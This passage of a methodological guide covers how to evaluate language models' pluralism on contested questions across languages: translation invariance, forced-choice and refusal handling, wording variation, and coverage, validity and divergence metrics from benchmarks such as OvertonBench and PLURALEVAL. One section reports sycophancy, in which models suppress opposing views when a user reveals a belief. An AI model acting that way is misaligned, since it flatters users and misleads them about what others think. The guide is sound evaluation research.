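Whether a translation should keep the same statement or the same function depends on the contested question. Questions about a text or a legal ruling should generally keep the same statement, because a change in content could call for a different ruling. For example, a question about the funeral prayer for an absent person has to be about that same prayer in every language. Questions about values often need to keep the same function, but each adaptation adds another possible explanation for a difference in the answers across languages. Running the literal version as well helps to check this. If both versions give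 similar results, the wording probably didn't cause the difference.

### Testing whether an item measures the same thing

Survey researchers have a statistical test for this problem. An item has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying attitude answer it in the same way whatever group they belong to. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the formal definition:

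F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the answer, ξ is the attitude, g is the group, and F is the distribution of answers. People with the same attitude should have the same distribution of answers, whatever their language.

Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so researchers ask several questions about it and fit a model such as

Xᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢ·ξ + εᵢ

The loading λᵢ is how strongly answers to question i rise with the attitude, the intercept τᵢ is the expected answer when the attitude is at zero, and εᵢ is noise. Researchers estimate the loadings and intercepts in each language and test whether they differ. If only the loadings match (metric invariance), researchers can compare how the attitude relates to other things, such as age. To compare average scores between languages, they need the intercepts to match too (scalar invariance). On the *libéral* question, French supporters of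 redistribution would score far lower than Americans with the same attitude, so the question would fail scalar invariance.

#### Invariance in tests of models

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, applied a related test to questions with right answers. They collected the responses of about 100 models to two translated benchmarks: MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Their simplest statistical model gives each language model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets the probability of a correct answer at

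P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The procedure has four steps.

1. Estimate the difficulty of every question separately in each language.
2. Take the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages, and use them as anchors to put English and the other language on a common scale. This allows for the language being harder overall.
3. For each remaining question, calculate how far its difficulty still differs from its difficulty in English.
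4. Test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, with a correction for testing many questions at once.

On average, 48.3% of the mathematics questions tested and 31.8% of the knowledge questions were significantly harder or easier than in English. For a model with an even chance of answering one of these flagged questions correctly, the probability moved by about 38 percentage points. Swahili had the highest share of flagged questions on the knowledge test, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on the mathematics test, at 63%. These percentages exclude the anchors, which are by design the most stable questions, so the share for a whole test is lower. If all the anchors count as unaffected, it is about 36% for mathematics.

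All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the largest models may show smaller shifts. But contested questions could easily produce larger shifts than the questions tested. Dhar and colleagues found that questions on science and medicine kept their relative difficulty across languages better than questions on business, the humanities and social science.

Opinion questions have been examined less formally. Levy Yeyati and colleagues say they didn't run a full invariance test, but checked whether conclusions held when the translation, wording or questionnaire changed. A full test needs many respondents in each language. An evaluator studying one model has only one respondent, and repeating the question 100 times gives 100 samples of that respondent's behaviour.

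Comparisons of models with people have worked poorly. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues that gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Such questionnaires often include pairs of opposed statements, so someone who agrees with one should disagree with the other. Scores on the two kinds of statement had correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 among people but between +0.61 and +0.81 among models, meaning that models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with its opposite. Such answering habits accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' responses, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

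Survey researchers disagree about how strictly to require invariance. *GYROval* notes that Welzel, who created a widely used index of "emancipative" values, rejects strict invariance as a requirement. Sokolov found that the index is not invariant across countries, except for the part about personal choices such as abortion. So when a benchmark compares a model with national survey results, the human figures may not be fully comparable with each other either.

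### How far to trust translated benchmarks

In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks, which contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. They counted each dataset once for every language it covers. Of these dataset-language pairs, 56% were translated from English, 36% were native and 8% were partly adapted. Because datasets covering many languages count more, these figures better describe what a tester would find for a typical language than how a typical designer works. Datasets for Europe and East Asia relied most on translation, and those for sub-Saharan Africa had the largest native share because researchers had built several from scratch for African languages.

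Translation also spreads contamination, where a model has seen a test during training. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite evidence that models that have memorised an English benchmark also score higher on translations of it. They looked for contamination in seven recent models by comparing scores on the original questions with scores on nine rewordings. They found signs of it in 67.9% of the model-language pairs for PAWS-X, an older test of paraphrasing, and 45.5% for MGSM, but only 1.7% for Global MMLU. The method is less reliable in languages with little training data, because the rewordings may be poor. On a contested question, a contaminated model might look more consistent than it is because it repeats, in every language, the answer it learned with the English version.

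Scores on translated tests can still correlate well with user ratings. Thellmann and colleagues compared 17 models' average scores on five translated benchmarks with the ratings those models received from Chatbot Arena users writing in the same language. Across seven languages, the correlation ranged from 0.57 for Czech to 0.90 for Polish. For the English originals it was 0.72, lower than for five of the seven translations. The correlations were weakest for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. In French and German they were about 0.35, which could be chance. TruthfulQA is also closer to disputed facts than the other four benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and reasoning.

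*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) favours native tests, those written originally in the language being tested, over translated ones. In Chinese, a native knowledge test correlated at 0.68 with human judgements, while two translated versions of an English test correlated at 0.47 and 0.49. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) objects that this comparison didn't control for models' general strength, since strong models tend to do well on everything. Native content also isn't enough to make a test match users' preferences. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), scores on INCLUDE, which draws on exams from many countries in their own languages, had a slight to moderate negative correlation with users' ratings. INCLUDE scores closely followed scores on an English knowledge test.

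Agreement with users' preferences shows that a test ranks models sensibly. An evaluator of contested questions, however, wants to know whether one model answers differently in two languages, and translation errors affect that comparison more. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) compared human and machine translations of the same questions. Model rankings were almost identical under the two kinds of translation, with a correlation of 0.97, but the correlation fell to 0.88 for rankings of languages by difficulty. Machine translation also lowered every model's average score, so a tester who relied on it could mistake errors in a Czech translation for weaknesses in the model's Czech.

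### Forced choice or open text

A forced-choice question makes the model pick one option, so the answer cannot show that the model can produce several readings. An open-ended answer can include all of them, but someone then has to identify which ones it includes.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* how much the choice of format matters. They found twelve earlier studies that had given models the Political Compass test, ten of which had forced the models to choose an option. In their own first experiment, they gave ten models the test's statements and its four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", without insisting on a choice. Even the most compliant, a Mistral model, chose an option for only 75.8% of the statements, and three of the four GPT models never chose one.

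The researchers read 100 of the replies that didn't pick an option. In 95, the model said it couldn't express an opinion. But 63 went on to argue both sides and 22 argued for one, and only 6 were refusals. All of these count as invalid on the questionnaire. By the standard of Overton pluralism, the 63 two-sided replies may have been the best in the study.

They then tried to force an answer, with instructions that ranged from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother. GPT-4 almost never complied. GPT-3.5 chose an option at least 80% of the time, while the Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the instructions included threats. A forced-choice study could therefore get different results from the same models depending on how forceful the instructions were.

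In the last experiment, they asked two models to write a text, such as a blog post, that took a clear stance on each statement. GPT-4 sorted the texts into "agree", "disagree" and "neither", and matched the human labels on at least 99% of a sample of 200. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in writing. Mistral did the same on 23 statements. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. This suggests that the agree-or-disagree format encouraged agreement, much as in Meyer's results.

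The models in these experiments are long out of date, and newer ones comply far more readily. Levy Yeyati and colleagues asked for a single digit and cut off each reply after five tokens. Only one of the 3,712 completed replies was unusable. This format makes scoring easy but leaves no room for a reply that describes both sides.

Researchers still defend forced choice. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) collected millions of responses and explains that longer answers would have made this impractical. It also cites evidence that models' political leanings point in the same direction across questionnaires. This defence is reasonable for a study of broad leanings, but it doesn't help an evaluator who needs to know whether a model mentions the Karaite reading of a verse.

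Open answers can also reveal problems with a question. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) notes that survey researchers use them to test a questionnaire before releasing it. If a model repeatedly mentions a ban on bicycles when asked about car-free streets in Spanish, but never when asked in English, the translation should be checked.

Multiple-choice and open-text questions work well together. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) uses multiple choice for its direct numerical comparisons, then repeats some of its tests in open text, which is closer to how people normally use an assistant. For contested questions, it makes sense to use open answers as the main evidence instead, with multiple choice as a supplement where survey data exist in that form.

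### Option order and first-token probabilities

In multiple-choice tests, the order of the options can affect which one a model picks. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the order in half of its samples. Average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the model tended to favour options near the end. The model had only about 3.5 billion parameters, so this is probably an extreme case. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found order effects in every model it tested. With some orderings, two models' choices seemed to depend little on the question.

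*Beyond Marginal Distributions* addresses order bias by reversing the options for half of the samples and averaging the results. This removes the bias from the mean but can create a false impression of pluralism. Suppose a model always picks the last of two options. Averaged over both orders, it appears to support each side 50% of the time, perfectly matching an evenly divided public. Evaluators should therefore publish the results for each order before combining them.

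Another shortcut uses the probabilities that a model assigns to every possible first token before it writes anything. Some researchers take the most probable option letter as the model's answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that this heavily misrepresents what instruction-tuned models write, especially on sensitive questions where a refusal is likely. A model about to write "I don't have personal opinions" still gives some probability to A and some to B, but comparing the two is little help in predicting the reply a user would see. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that models generally scored better on a knowledge test when researchers used the written answer instead.

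Comparing probabilities between languages is also difficult because the result can depend on which translation the tester picks. *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (Poelman and de Lhoneux, 2026) gives a hypothetical example using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A Spanish question about whether someone plays chess scores 20, while "Do you know how to play chess" scores 22 and "Can you play chess" scores 18. Spanish therefore looks easier than English with the first translation and harder with the second. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) adds that averages per token depend on how the software splits each language into tokens, and recommends comparing totals for whole sentences with equivalent meaning. An evaluator who only wants to know which readings a model gives can avoid these problems by using its written replies.

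### What to do with refusals

Many studies drop refusals or group them with other awkward replies. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, the "refused" category for open answers combines three kinds of reply that a user would experience very differently: explicit refusals, neutral answers such as "Neither" where the original options had no such choice, and replies that don't fit the question.

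Dropping refusals from the results can completely hide a difference between languages. Suppose a tester asks a model about car-free streets 100 times in English and 100 times in Spanish. In English, 60 replies favour broad expansion and 40 favour exemptions. In Spanish, 30 favour broad expansion, 20 favour exemptions, and 50 are refusals. Without the refusals, the replies in both languages split 60% to 40%, although a Spanish speaker gets no answer half the time.

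It is better to classify every reply before excluding any:

- It takes one position.
- It sets out two or more positions, with or without a statement that the model has no opinion.
- It refuses and gives no positions.
- It misunderstands the question or answers a different one.
- It is missing or cut off for technical reasons.

The tester can safely exclude only technical failures, and should retry those first. A response's opening words are a poor guide to the rest of it. Röttger and colleagues' results imply that a program would usually be wrong to count a response as a refusal because it opens with "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions."

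### Instructions, reasoning and search

A tester can ask a question in Spanish and write the instructions in either Spanish or English. Chen and Jumelet compared these approaches on their grammar test, using the largest instruction-tuned model from each of six families. Average accuracy was 78.3% with no instructions, 80.1% with English instructions and 80.6% with instructions in the language being tested. Instructions in that language helped most where training data was scarce, and models also understand less of what they read in those languages. Grammar questions are very different from contested ones, so these figures are only a rough guide. The best default is to write everything in the user's language, because most users do, and to run a smaller set with English instructions as a check.

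According to *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, models reason in English whatever language the prompt is in. A Spanish answer might come from an English chain of thought and present the readings that are usual in English. If the developer makes the reasoning visible, the tester should record what language it is in.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user writes anything. The closest evidence on its effect comes from Levy Yeyati and colleagues, who also told the models to answer as supporters of five Argentine political camps. Without a persona, Qwen-2.5 showed no robust differences between languages, but differences appeared under four of the five personas. Mistral Large showed differences without a persona, but these did not carry over when it was given one. Results from a model tested without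 a system prompt may therefore not hold for a product that has one. The tester should publish any system prompt in full and translate it as carefully as the question.

When a model can search the web, its answers depend on the search engine and the day as well as on its training. A model that searches in French, for example, will mostly find French pages. Testers who want to study the model itself should switch search off. Testers who want to know what users of a product see should leave it on, save the pages the model cites, and run all the languages on the same day.

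### How many wordings to use

Röttger and colleagues used ten wordings of the request that preceded each statement. When they replaced a question about how GPT-3.5 "perceives" the statement with an instruction to "state" its opinion, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements across the ten wordings. Levy Yeyati and colleagues reworded the statements themselves by machine-translating them into German and back. GPT-3.5 had scored 2.1 points further right on the economic axis in Spanish than in English, but this gap disappeared after the rewording. Four of the five models, including three that had shown almost no gap, now scored clearly further left in Spanish than in English.

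Neither study establishes how many wordings are enough, but some arithmetic helps. Suppose a model's score varies between wordings with standard deviation σ_w, and between repeats of one wording with standard deviation σ_r. With W wordings and R repeats of each, the standard error of the average is

SE = √(σ_w²/W + σ_r²/(W·R))

If σ_w is 1 point and σ_r is half a point, asking one wording 20 times gives a standard error of about 1.0. Asking ten wordings twice each also takes 20 replies but gives a standard error of about 0.34. Repeating the same wordings more times doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of wording. A tester can start with about ten wordings, estimate both standard deviations from the results, and add wordings until the standard error is clearly smaller than the difference that would matter.

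### A checklist for one question in three languages

Suppose an evaluator wants to ask "Should the city expand its car-free streets?" in English, Spanish and French.

1. Write down what must stay constant. Here it is the removal of private cars from more streets. Whether bicycles and deliveries may stay is for the model to raise.
2. Get two independent translations into each language, of which one can be from a machine. The everyday terms *calles peatonales* and *rues piétonnes* mean "pedestrian streets" and may suggest a ban on bicycles. *Calles sin coches* and *rues sans voitures* are more literal but less usual. Record which one you chose and why.
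3. Ask a few native speakers to explain the question in their own words, and fix any misunderstanding before testing a model.
4. Prepare ten wordings in each language and match them across languages, so that a blunt English version has a blunt French counterpart. Use both translations among them.
5. Put the instructions and any system prompt in the language of the question. Switch web search off, and fix the reasoning mode and the other settings.
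6. Collect open answers first, asking each wording twice in a new conversation. This gives 60 replies.
7. If survey data make multiple choice useful, run each wording once with the options in each order, which gives another 60 replies. Include "it depends" if the survey did, and keep the two orders separate.
8. Classify every reply, including refusals, before excluding any. Have a native speaker check a sample in each language.
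9. Repeat a few wordings with English instructions, with the other reasoning mode and with search on.
10. Save the replies with the exact model version, the date, the settings and all the wordings, so that someone who disagrees with a translation can replace it and run the test again.

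## Measuring how many of the defensible readings an answer covers

Once the tester has saved the replies, someone has to compare each one with the reference set. Wu and Bodhwani define the two scores for this as

Coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H|

Validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|

O_H is the reference set, O_M is the set of views in the model's answer, and the numerator of each fraction is the number of views that appear in both. Suppose the reference set has four readings, A to D, and an answer contains A, B and an invented view, X. Its coverage is 2/4 and its validity is 2/3. If the model adds three more invented views, coverage stays the same and validity falls to 2/6.

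| Views in the answer | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, X | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| A, B, X and three more invented views | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| A only | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| A in three wordings, B, X, if the grader counts each wording as a view | 0.50 | 0.80 |

An evaluator needs both scores, because a one-sided answer can have perfect validity and a long list of guesses can have high coverage. Graders should merge restatements before counting, because otherwise a model could raise its validity by repeating itself, as the last row shows.

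The hard part of measuring coverage is deciding whether a passage in an answer matches a reading. Researchers have done this by asking people who hold that view, using a language model, or measuring the distance between texts.

### OvertonBench

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built a benchmark, OvertonBench, that asks people whether a reply represents their own view. Their 1,208 participants matched the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were political, on topics such as gun control and tariffs, and 45 came from the PRISM project and concerned everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each participant received three questions at random and did three things for each:

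1. They wrote a short answer of their own.
2. They read replies from eight models and rated, from 1 to 5, how far each one represented their perspective.
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten answers by other participants.

This produced 28,992 ratings, from about 60 people per question.

A program adapted from Polis, a system for mapping public opinion, grouped people who had voted alike into clusters. It tried many settings for each question and kept the grouping that best separated the clusters. The political questions had 9.6 clusters on average, and the others had 7.1. Participants approved of 85% of the statements from their own cluster and 49% of those from other clusters, so the clusters' views differ but overlap.

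A reply represents a cluster if the cluster's members give it an average rating of at least 4, which the scale labels "mostly represented". A model's score on a question is the share of clusters it represents, and its OvertonScore is the average over all questions. A weighted version counts each cluster in proportion to its size. On gun control, for example, o4-mini represented two of the six clusters, which contained about 61% and 5% of participants, so it scored 0.33 unweighted and 0.66 weighted. The other seven models represented no clusters on that question.

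The averaging rule is stricter than the definition it is meant to implement, which requires only that most people who hold a view feel represented. If three members of a cluster rate a reply 5 and two rate it 1, most of them feel represented, but the average is 3.4 and the cluster doesn't count as covered.

The table gives scores adjusted for the difficulty of the questions.

| Model | All questions | All questions, weighted | Political questions | Everyday values |
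|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

Poole-Dayan and colleagues summarise the models' scores as ranging from 0.35 to 0.41. Most differences between models are too small to interpret, and only Gemma's unweighted score differed significantly from the average. The ranking also depends on the topic, with DeepSeek V3 last on the political questions and first on the others.

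The low scores are a firmer result. Even if a cluster counts as represented when any of the eight models satisfied it, the score is only 0.69. The weighted scores are also poor. Only DeepSeek V3 scored above 0.52, which is what a hypothetical reply would score if it satisfied only the largest cluster on each question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large clusters may be harder to satisfy because people who share a view don't always agree on whether a reply represents it.

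#### Clusters of one person

Some of the clusters are tiny. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet represented four of the eight clusters, a coverage of 0.50. Those four together contained 6.8% of the participants, or about four people, so each must have contained just one person. A small group can deserve a place in a reference set, as the Karaites do, but one person's votes on about ten statements are weak evidence of a distinct viewpoint.

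A score of 1.0 is also a doubtful target when some clusters are tiny. A question about firing government workers produced 19 clusters from about 60 people, and a reply that fully represented all of them would be too long for most readers. Evaluators who use this method should set a minimum cluster size in advance and report both weighted and unweighted scores.

The threshold of 4 also affects the ranking. Poole-Dayan and colleagues repeated the analysis with thresholds from 3.6 to 3.9 and describe the rankings as stable. The same three models stayed on top, but the median agreement with the original unweighted ranking was 0.64, where 1 means no change. This is equivalent to about five of the 28 pairs of models swapping order.

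#### The automated version

Repeating a study of this size for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could stand in for the participants on the 15 political questions. Gemini reads a participant's written answer and their ratings of other models' replies to the same question, then predicts how the participant would rate a new reply.

The reported rank correlation with the human scores is 0.88, where 1 means identical rankings. This figure overstates the judge's agreement with people. The researchers replaced one model's human ratings at a time with the judge's predictions, ranked all eight models again, and averaged the eight correlations. Because the other seven models kept their human ratings, even a judge that placed the eighth at random would average about 0.84. Ranking all eight models by the judge's scores gives a correlation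 of only about 0.26. Much of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without Claude, the correlation is about 0.68.

The judge's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the participant's ratings of the other seven replies gives an error of 0.70, so the judge adds little to what the participant has already supplied. It also can't score replies to a new question, or to one in another language, until people have answered that question and rated some replies.

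Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge to narrow down the models first, then running a human study on the finalists. The judge's top four included three of the people's top four, while four models chosen at random would have included two on average.

As of June 2026, the project's leaderboard, run by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, still listed only the original eight models, which are all now out of date. The paper's appendix adds three newer models, which only the judge has scored, and only on the political questions. Grok-4 got 0.35, GPT-5.1 got 0.33, and Gemini 3 Pro came last of all eleven with 0.19. Because the judge misplaced Claude so badly, these scores don't show whether coverage has risen or fallen with newer models.

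### PLURALEVAL and WildSCOPE

PLURALEVAL, a four-step framework that Mundada and colleagues developed, uses written comments instead of participants. Their dataset, WildSCOPE, contains about 1,200 Reddit threads from forums on economics, politics and personal disputes.

1. Split each comment into atomic claims, each expressing one opinion. "Close the centre to cars, but let delivery vans in before ten" would become two claims.
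2. Group the claims that express the same opinion and summarise each group. The summaries form the reference set for that thread.
3. Ask the model for a number of possible opinions, such as ten, in a single reply.
4. Have an automated judge decide which of the summaries the reply expresses, then calculate coverage, validity and their harmonic mean.

Splitting the comments first makes the matching fairer, because a reply that mentions only the delivery vans would otherwise count as matching either the whole comment or none of it.

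The third step, which requests ten opinions, tests only whether a model can list the range of views when a user asks for it. Most people who describe a quarrel and ask whether they were wrong don't request a list, and a model that can produce ten opinions might still give them only one.

#### When the user reveals a belief

Mundada and colleagues' main finding is that coverage falls when the prompt reveals what the user believes, because the model suppresses opposing views. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. In a related test, GPT-4.1 had to say which of two opinions had received more votes on Reddit. In one version, its accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.2% when the prompt included a belief. So the belief affected the model's judgement of what other people think, as well as which views it mentioned.

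A test that uses only neutral questions will therefore overstate the coverage that many users get. An evaluator can add versions of each question in which the user takes a side, one for each reading. For the car-free streets, the same question would come from a user who wants broad expansion, one who wants exemptions and one who wants no change.

#### Errors in matching

When a peer reviewer asked how reliable the matching was, Mundada and colleagues had two people check 100 of the judge's decisions. They agreed with 80. In most of the other 20, the judge had wrongly accepted a subtly different opinion on the same topic. If half of the 100 decisions were accepted matches, and nearly all the disagreements fell among them, up to two fifths of the accepted matches were wrong. A reported coverage of 0.50 could then correspond to a true figure of about 0.30.

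Mundada and colleagues argue that the judge's leniency affects all models alike and so doesn't distort comparisons between them. That is plausible when models write in similar ways, but a lenient judge probably helps vague answers more than precise ones. For example, it could accept "Some people worry about the effect on business" as a match for several different opinions about shops, deliveries and tourism.

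The reviewer also asked whether higher scores correspond to what people perceive as pluralism. Mundada and colleagues replied that this would be hard to test because the annotators would have to know all the viewpoints in the thread. OvertonBench avoids this difficulty because each participant answers only about their own view.

### Matching individual human responses

Both benchmarks group opinions before they measure anything, so an error in the grouping carries over into the score. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, skip the grouping and compare model outputs with individual human responses. They convert every text into an embedding and count a human response as covered if at least one model output lies within a set distance of it. The distance is the median gap between a human response and its fifteenth-nearest human neighbour. The in-boundary rate,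 a second score that works much like validity, is the share of model outputs within that distance of some human response.

In their example, four people suggest uses for a rope: "Lasso cattle", "Lasso cows and steer", "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt". A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash. Its first suggestion matches two of the human responses and its second matches one, so it covers three of the four. Two of its three suggestions are within the boundary. Popular ideas count for more, since every person who has one adds a response to cover.

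The most useful part of the design is its human baseline. Yang and colleagues set aside a second sample of human responses, the same size as the model's, and scored it the same way.

| Task | Models' coverage | People's coverage | Models' in-boundary rate | People's in-boundary rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for objects | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Naming unrelated words | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
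| Harry Potter fan fiction | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The models stayed within the human range slightly more often than other people did, but covered only about half as much of it or less. They did worst on responses far from the centre. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, which makes a model's choice of words more random, increased coverage on the first task from 0.21 to 0.50 but lowered the in-boundary rate from 0.97 to 0.92.

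These tasks are creative, and the five models were small open ones, so the results are weak evidence about contested questions. But the baseline would work well for such questions. OvertonBench compares models against a perfect score of 1.0, and nobody knows how close a well-informed person could get. An evaluator could ask several specialists to write a balanced answer to each question and score those answers alongside the models'. If the specialists averaged 0.60, a model's score of 0.40 would look much better than it does against 1.0.

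The embedding-based matching itself is less suitable. In PaliBench, embeddings treated "monks" and "mendicants" as nearly identical, and they may also place one text arguing for car-free streets close to another arguing against them if the two use much the same vocabulary. Such errors are tolerable when matching fan fiction, but not when measuring which side an answer takes.

### Comparing the shares of each view

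Distributional pluralism needs a different measure, such as total variation distance. With P for the human shares and Q for the model's, its formula is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that would have to move between answers to make two distributions identical. Suppose 70% of people hold the first of three views, 20% the second and 10% the third, and a model gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The distance is ½(0 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, which is low on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the model never gives the view that 10% of people hold. Wu and Bodhwani, who give this example, recommend checking separately for missing views.

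Jensen–Shannon divergence is more sensitive to this error. It compares each set of shares with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) log₂(P(y)/M(y))

With base-2 logarithms, the result ranges from 0 when the shares are identical to 1 when the sets have no answer in common. The table compares the model above with two that keep all three views.

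| Model's shares | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Views erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3, 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.057 | 1 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.037 | 0 |

Total variation doesn't distinguish between the first two models and ranks the third last. Jensen–Shannon divergence ranks the first model last, but 0.057 looks small to anyone who doesn't know what caused it. The simplest remedy is to list every view that the model never gave but at least a stated share of people hold.

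KL divergence with the human shares first is infinite whenever the model gives no probability to a view that some people hold. With the model's shares first, it is 0.18 in this example, so a report that uses KL divergence has to state the direction. Reports should also state the base of the logarithm and whether they use Jensen–Shannon divergence or its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance.

A view can also be missing by chance. If a model gives a view in 10% of its replies, there is about a 35% chance that none of ten replies will include it. It takes 29 replies to bring that chance below 5%, or 59 if the model gives the view in only 5% of its replies.

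*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) uses both coverage and divergence to compare book reviews by people and by models. When prompted with different personas, Gemini 2.5 mentioned 98% of the aspects of books that human reviewers discussed, with a divergence of 0.11 from the human proportions. Every model scored better on both measures with personas than with a higher temperature. However, these scores describe a whole collection of reviews, and a user who asks for one review sees only a small part of that range.

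### How well automated judges count and match views

An automated judge has to recognise when two passages express the same view and when they don't. *PERSPECTRA* tests both skills, with 500 examples for each task. In the counting task, a model reports how many distinct opinions appear in a paragraph made by joining several arguments, some of which restate the same opinion.

| | Exact count | Average error in the count | Argument matched to the right opinion | Argument matched to the right side |
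|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 44.0% | 1.01 | 90.6% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 1.38 | 74.8% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.0% | 0.94 | 71.6% | 81.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 36.2% | 0.97 | 72.0% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.2% | 1.48 | 85.4% | 95.0% |

Counting the opinions is hard for people as well as models. People got the exact number less than half the time, and two models had a slightly smaller average error. This suggests that the boundaries between opinions are partly a matter of choice, and that some of the model answers marked as errors are reasonable alternatives to the answer key.

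On 47 paragraphs, all twelve models miscounted the opinions, and 71.5% of those wrong counts were too high. Models tended to mistake differences in wording for differences of opinion. One paragraph, for example, contained eight passages that expressed four opinions, and four of those passages made the same claim in different words, that schools harm pupils' mental health by enforcing conformity.

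Splitting views in this way distorts validity. The answer that gives A, B and an invented view X has a validity of 0.67. If the judge splits X into three, validity drops to 0.40, although the answer hasn't changed. Splitting A into three instead would raise validity to 0.80.

Matching errors mostly involved similar opinions on the same side. One argument held that trophy hunting pays for conservation and also mentioned money for local people. A model could easily match it to "Trophy hunting benefits local communities" instead of the correct "Trophy hunting helps conservation efforts". A judge that often makes this mistake can still distinguish supporters from opponents, so it may be adequate for a question with two sides but inadequate for one on which four schools of law differ.

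In a third task, models and people judged which side a paragraph favoured overall. GPT-4o was right 76.4% of the time and people 85.6%. Of the 34 paragraphs that every model got wrong, 20 conceded a point before arguing the opposite, for example by admitting that cannabis carries health risks and then calling for its legalisation. Answers to contested questions contain many such concessions, so any test of a judge should include many too.

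All twelve models are old by now, and current ones may well do better. An evaluator can test this rather than assume it by running the chosen judge on a few hundred of these examples.

### Judges and unfamiliar traditions

As a precaution, Wu and Bodhwani advise checking automated judges against people, particularly on perspectives that may be unfamiliar to the judge. They cite no measurement of how often judges fail on such perspectives. A judge trained on few examples of a small tradition's reading, such as the Karaite reading of the verse about the kid, could mark it as invented and lower the validity score of a correct answer. It could also mistake the Karaite reading for a loose statement of the rabbinic one and give the model no credit for it.

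A judge's high overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy on a small school. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of the pairs from well-known schools but only 50% of the pairs from a small school, which makes up 5% of all pairs. Its overall accuracy is still 88%. The evaluator therefore has to publish the judge's accuracy for each tradition. The evaluator also has to publish it for each language, because FiqhQA's graders agreed less in Arabic than in English.

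If the prompt includes each reading in full, with its reasons, technical terms and the names of its supporters, the judge can compare two texts instead of recalling what a school teaches. The evaluator can test the judge on passages written by specialists from the tradition. Some should restate a reading in new words, and others should change a single important detail, such as which schools prescribe the funeral prayer for an absent person. A judge that accepts the altered passages is too lenient to use without human graders.

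Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Models trained on similar text may all be unfamiliar with the same tradition, and then their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

### Whether naming a reading represents it fairly

Coverage counts a reading as present or absent, so a single clause can earn as much credit as a careful explanation. Consider three answers about the funeral prayer for an absent person:

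- "Scholars disagree about whether this prayer is prescribed."
- "Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists prescribe it, because the Prophet prayed for the Najashi. Hanafi and Maliki jurists do not."
- "Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists prescribe it, because the Prophet prayed for the Najashi. Hanafi and Maliki jurists do not, because they regard that prayer as a privilege of the Prophet."

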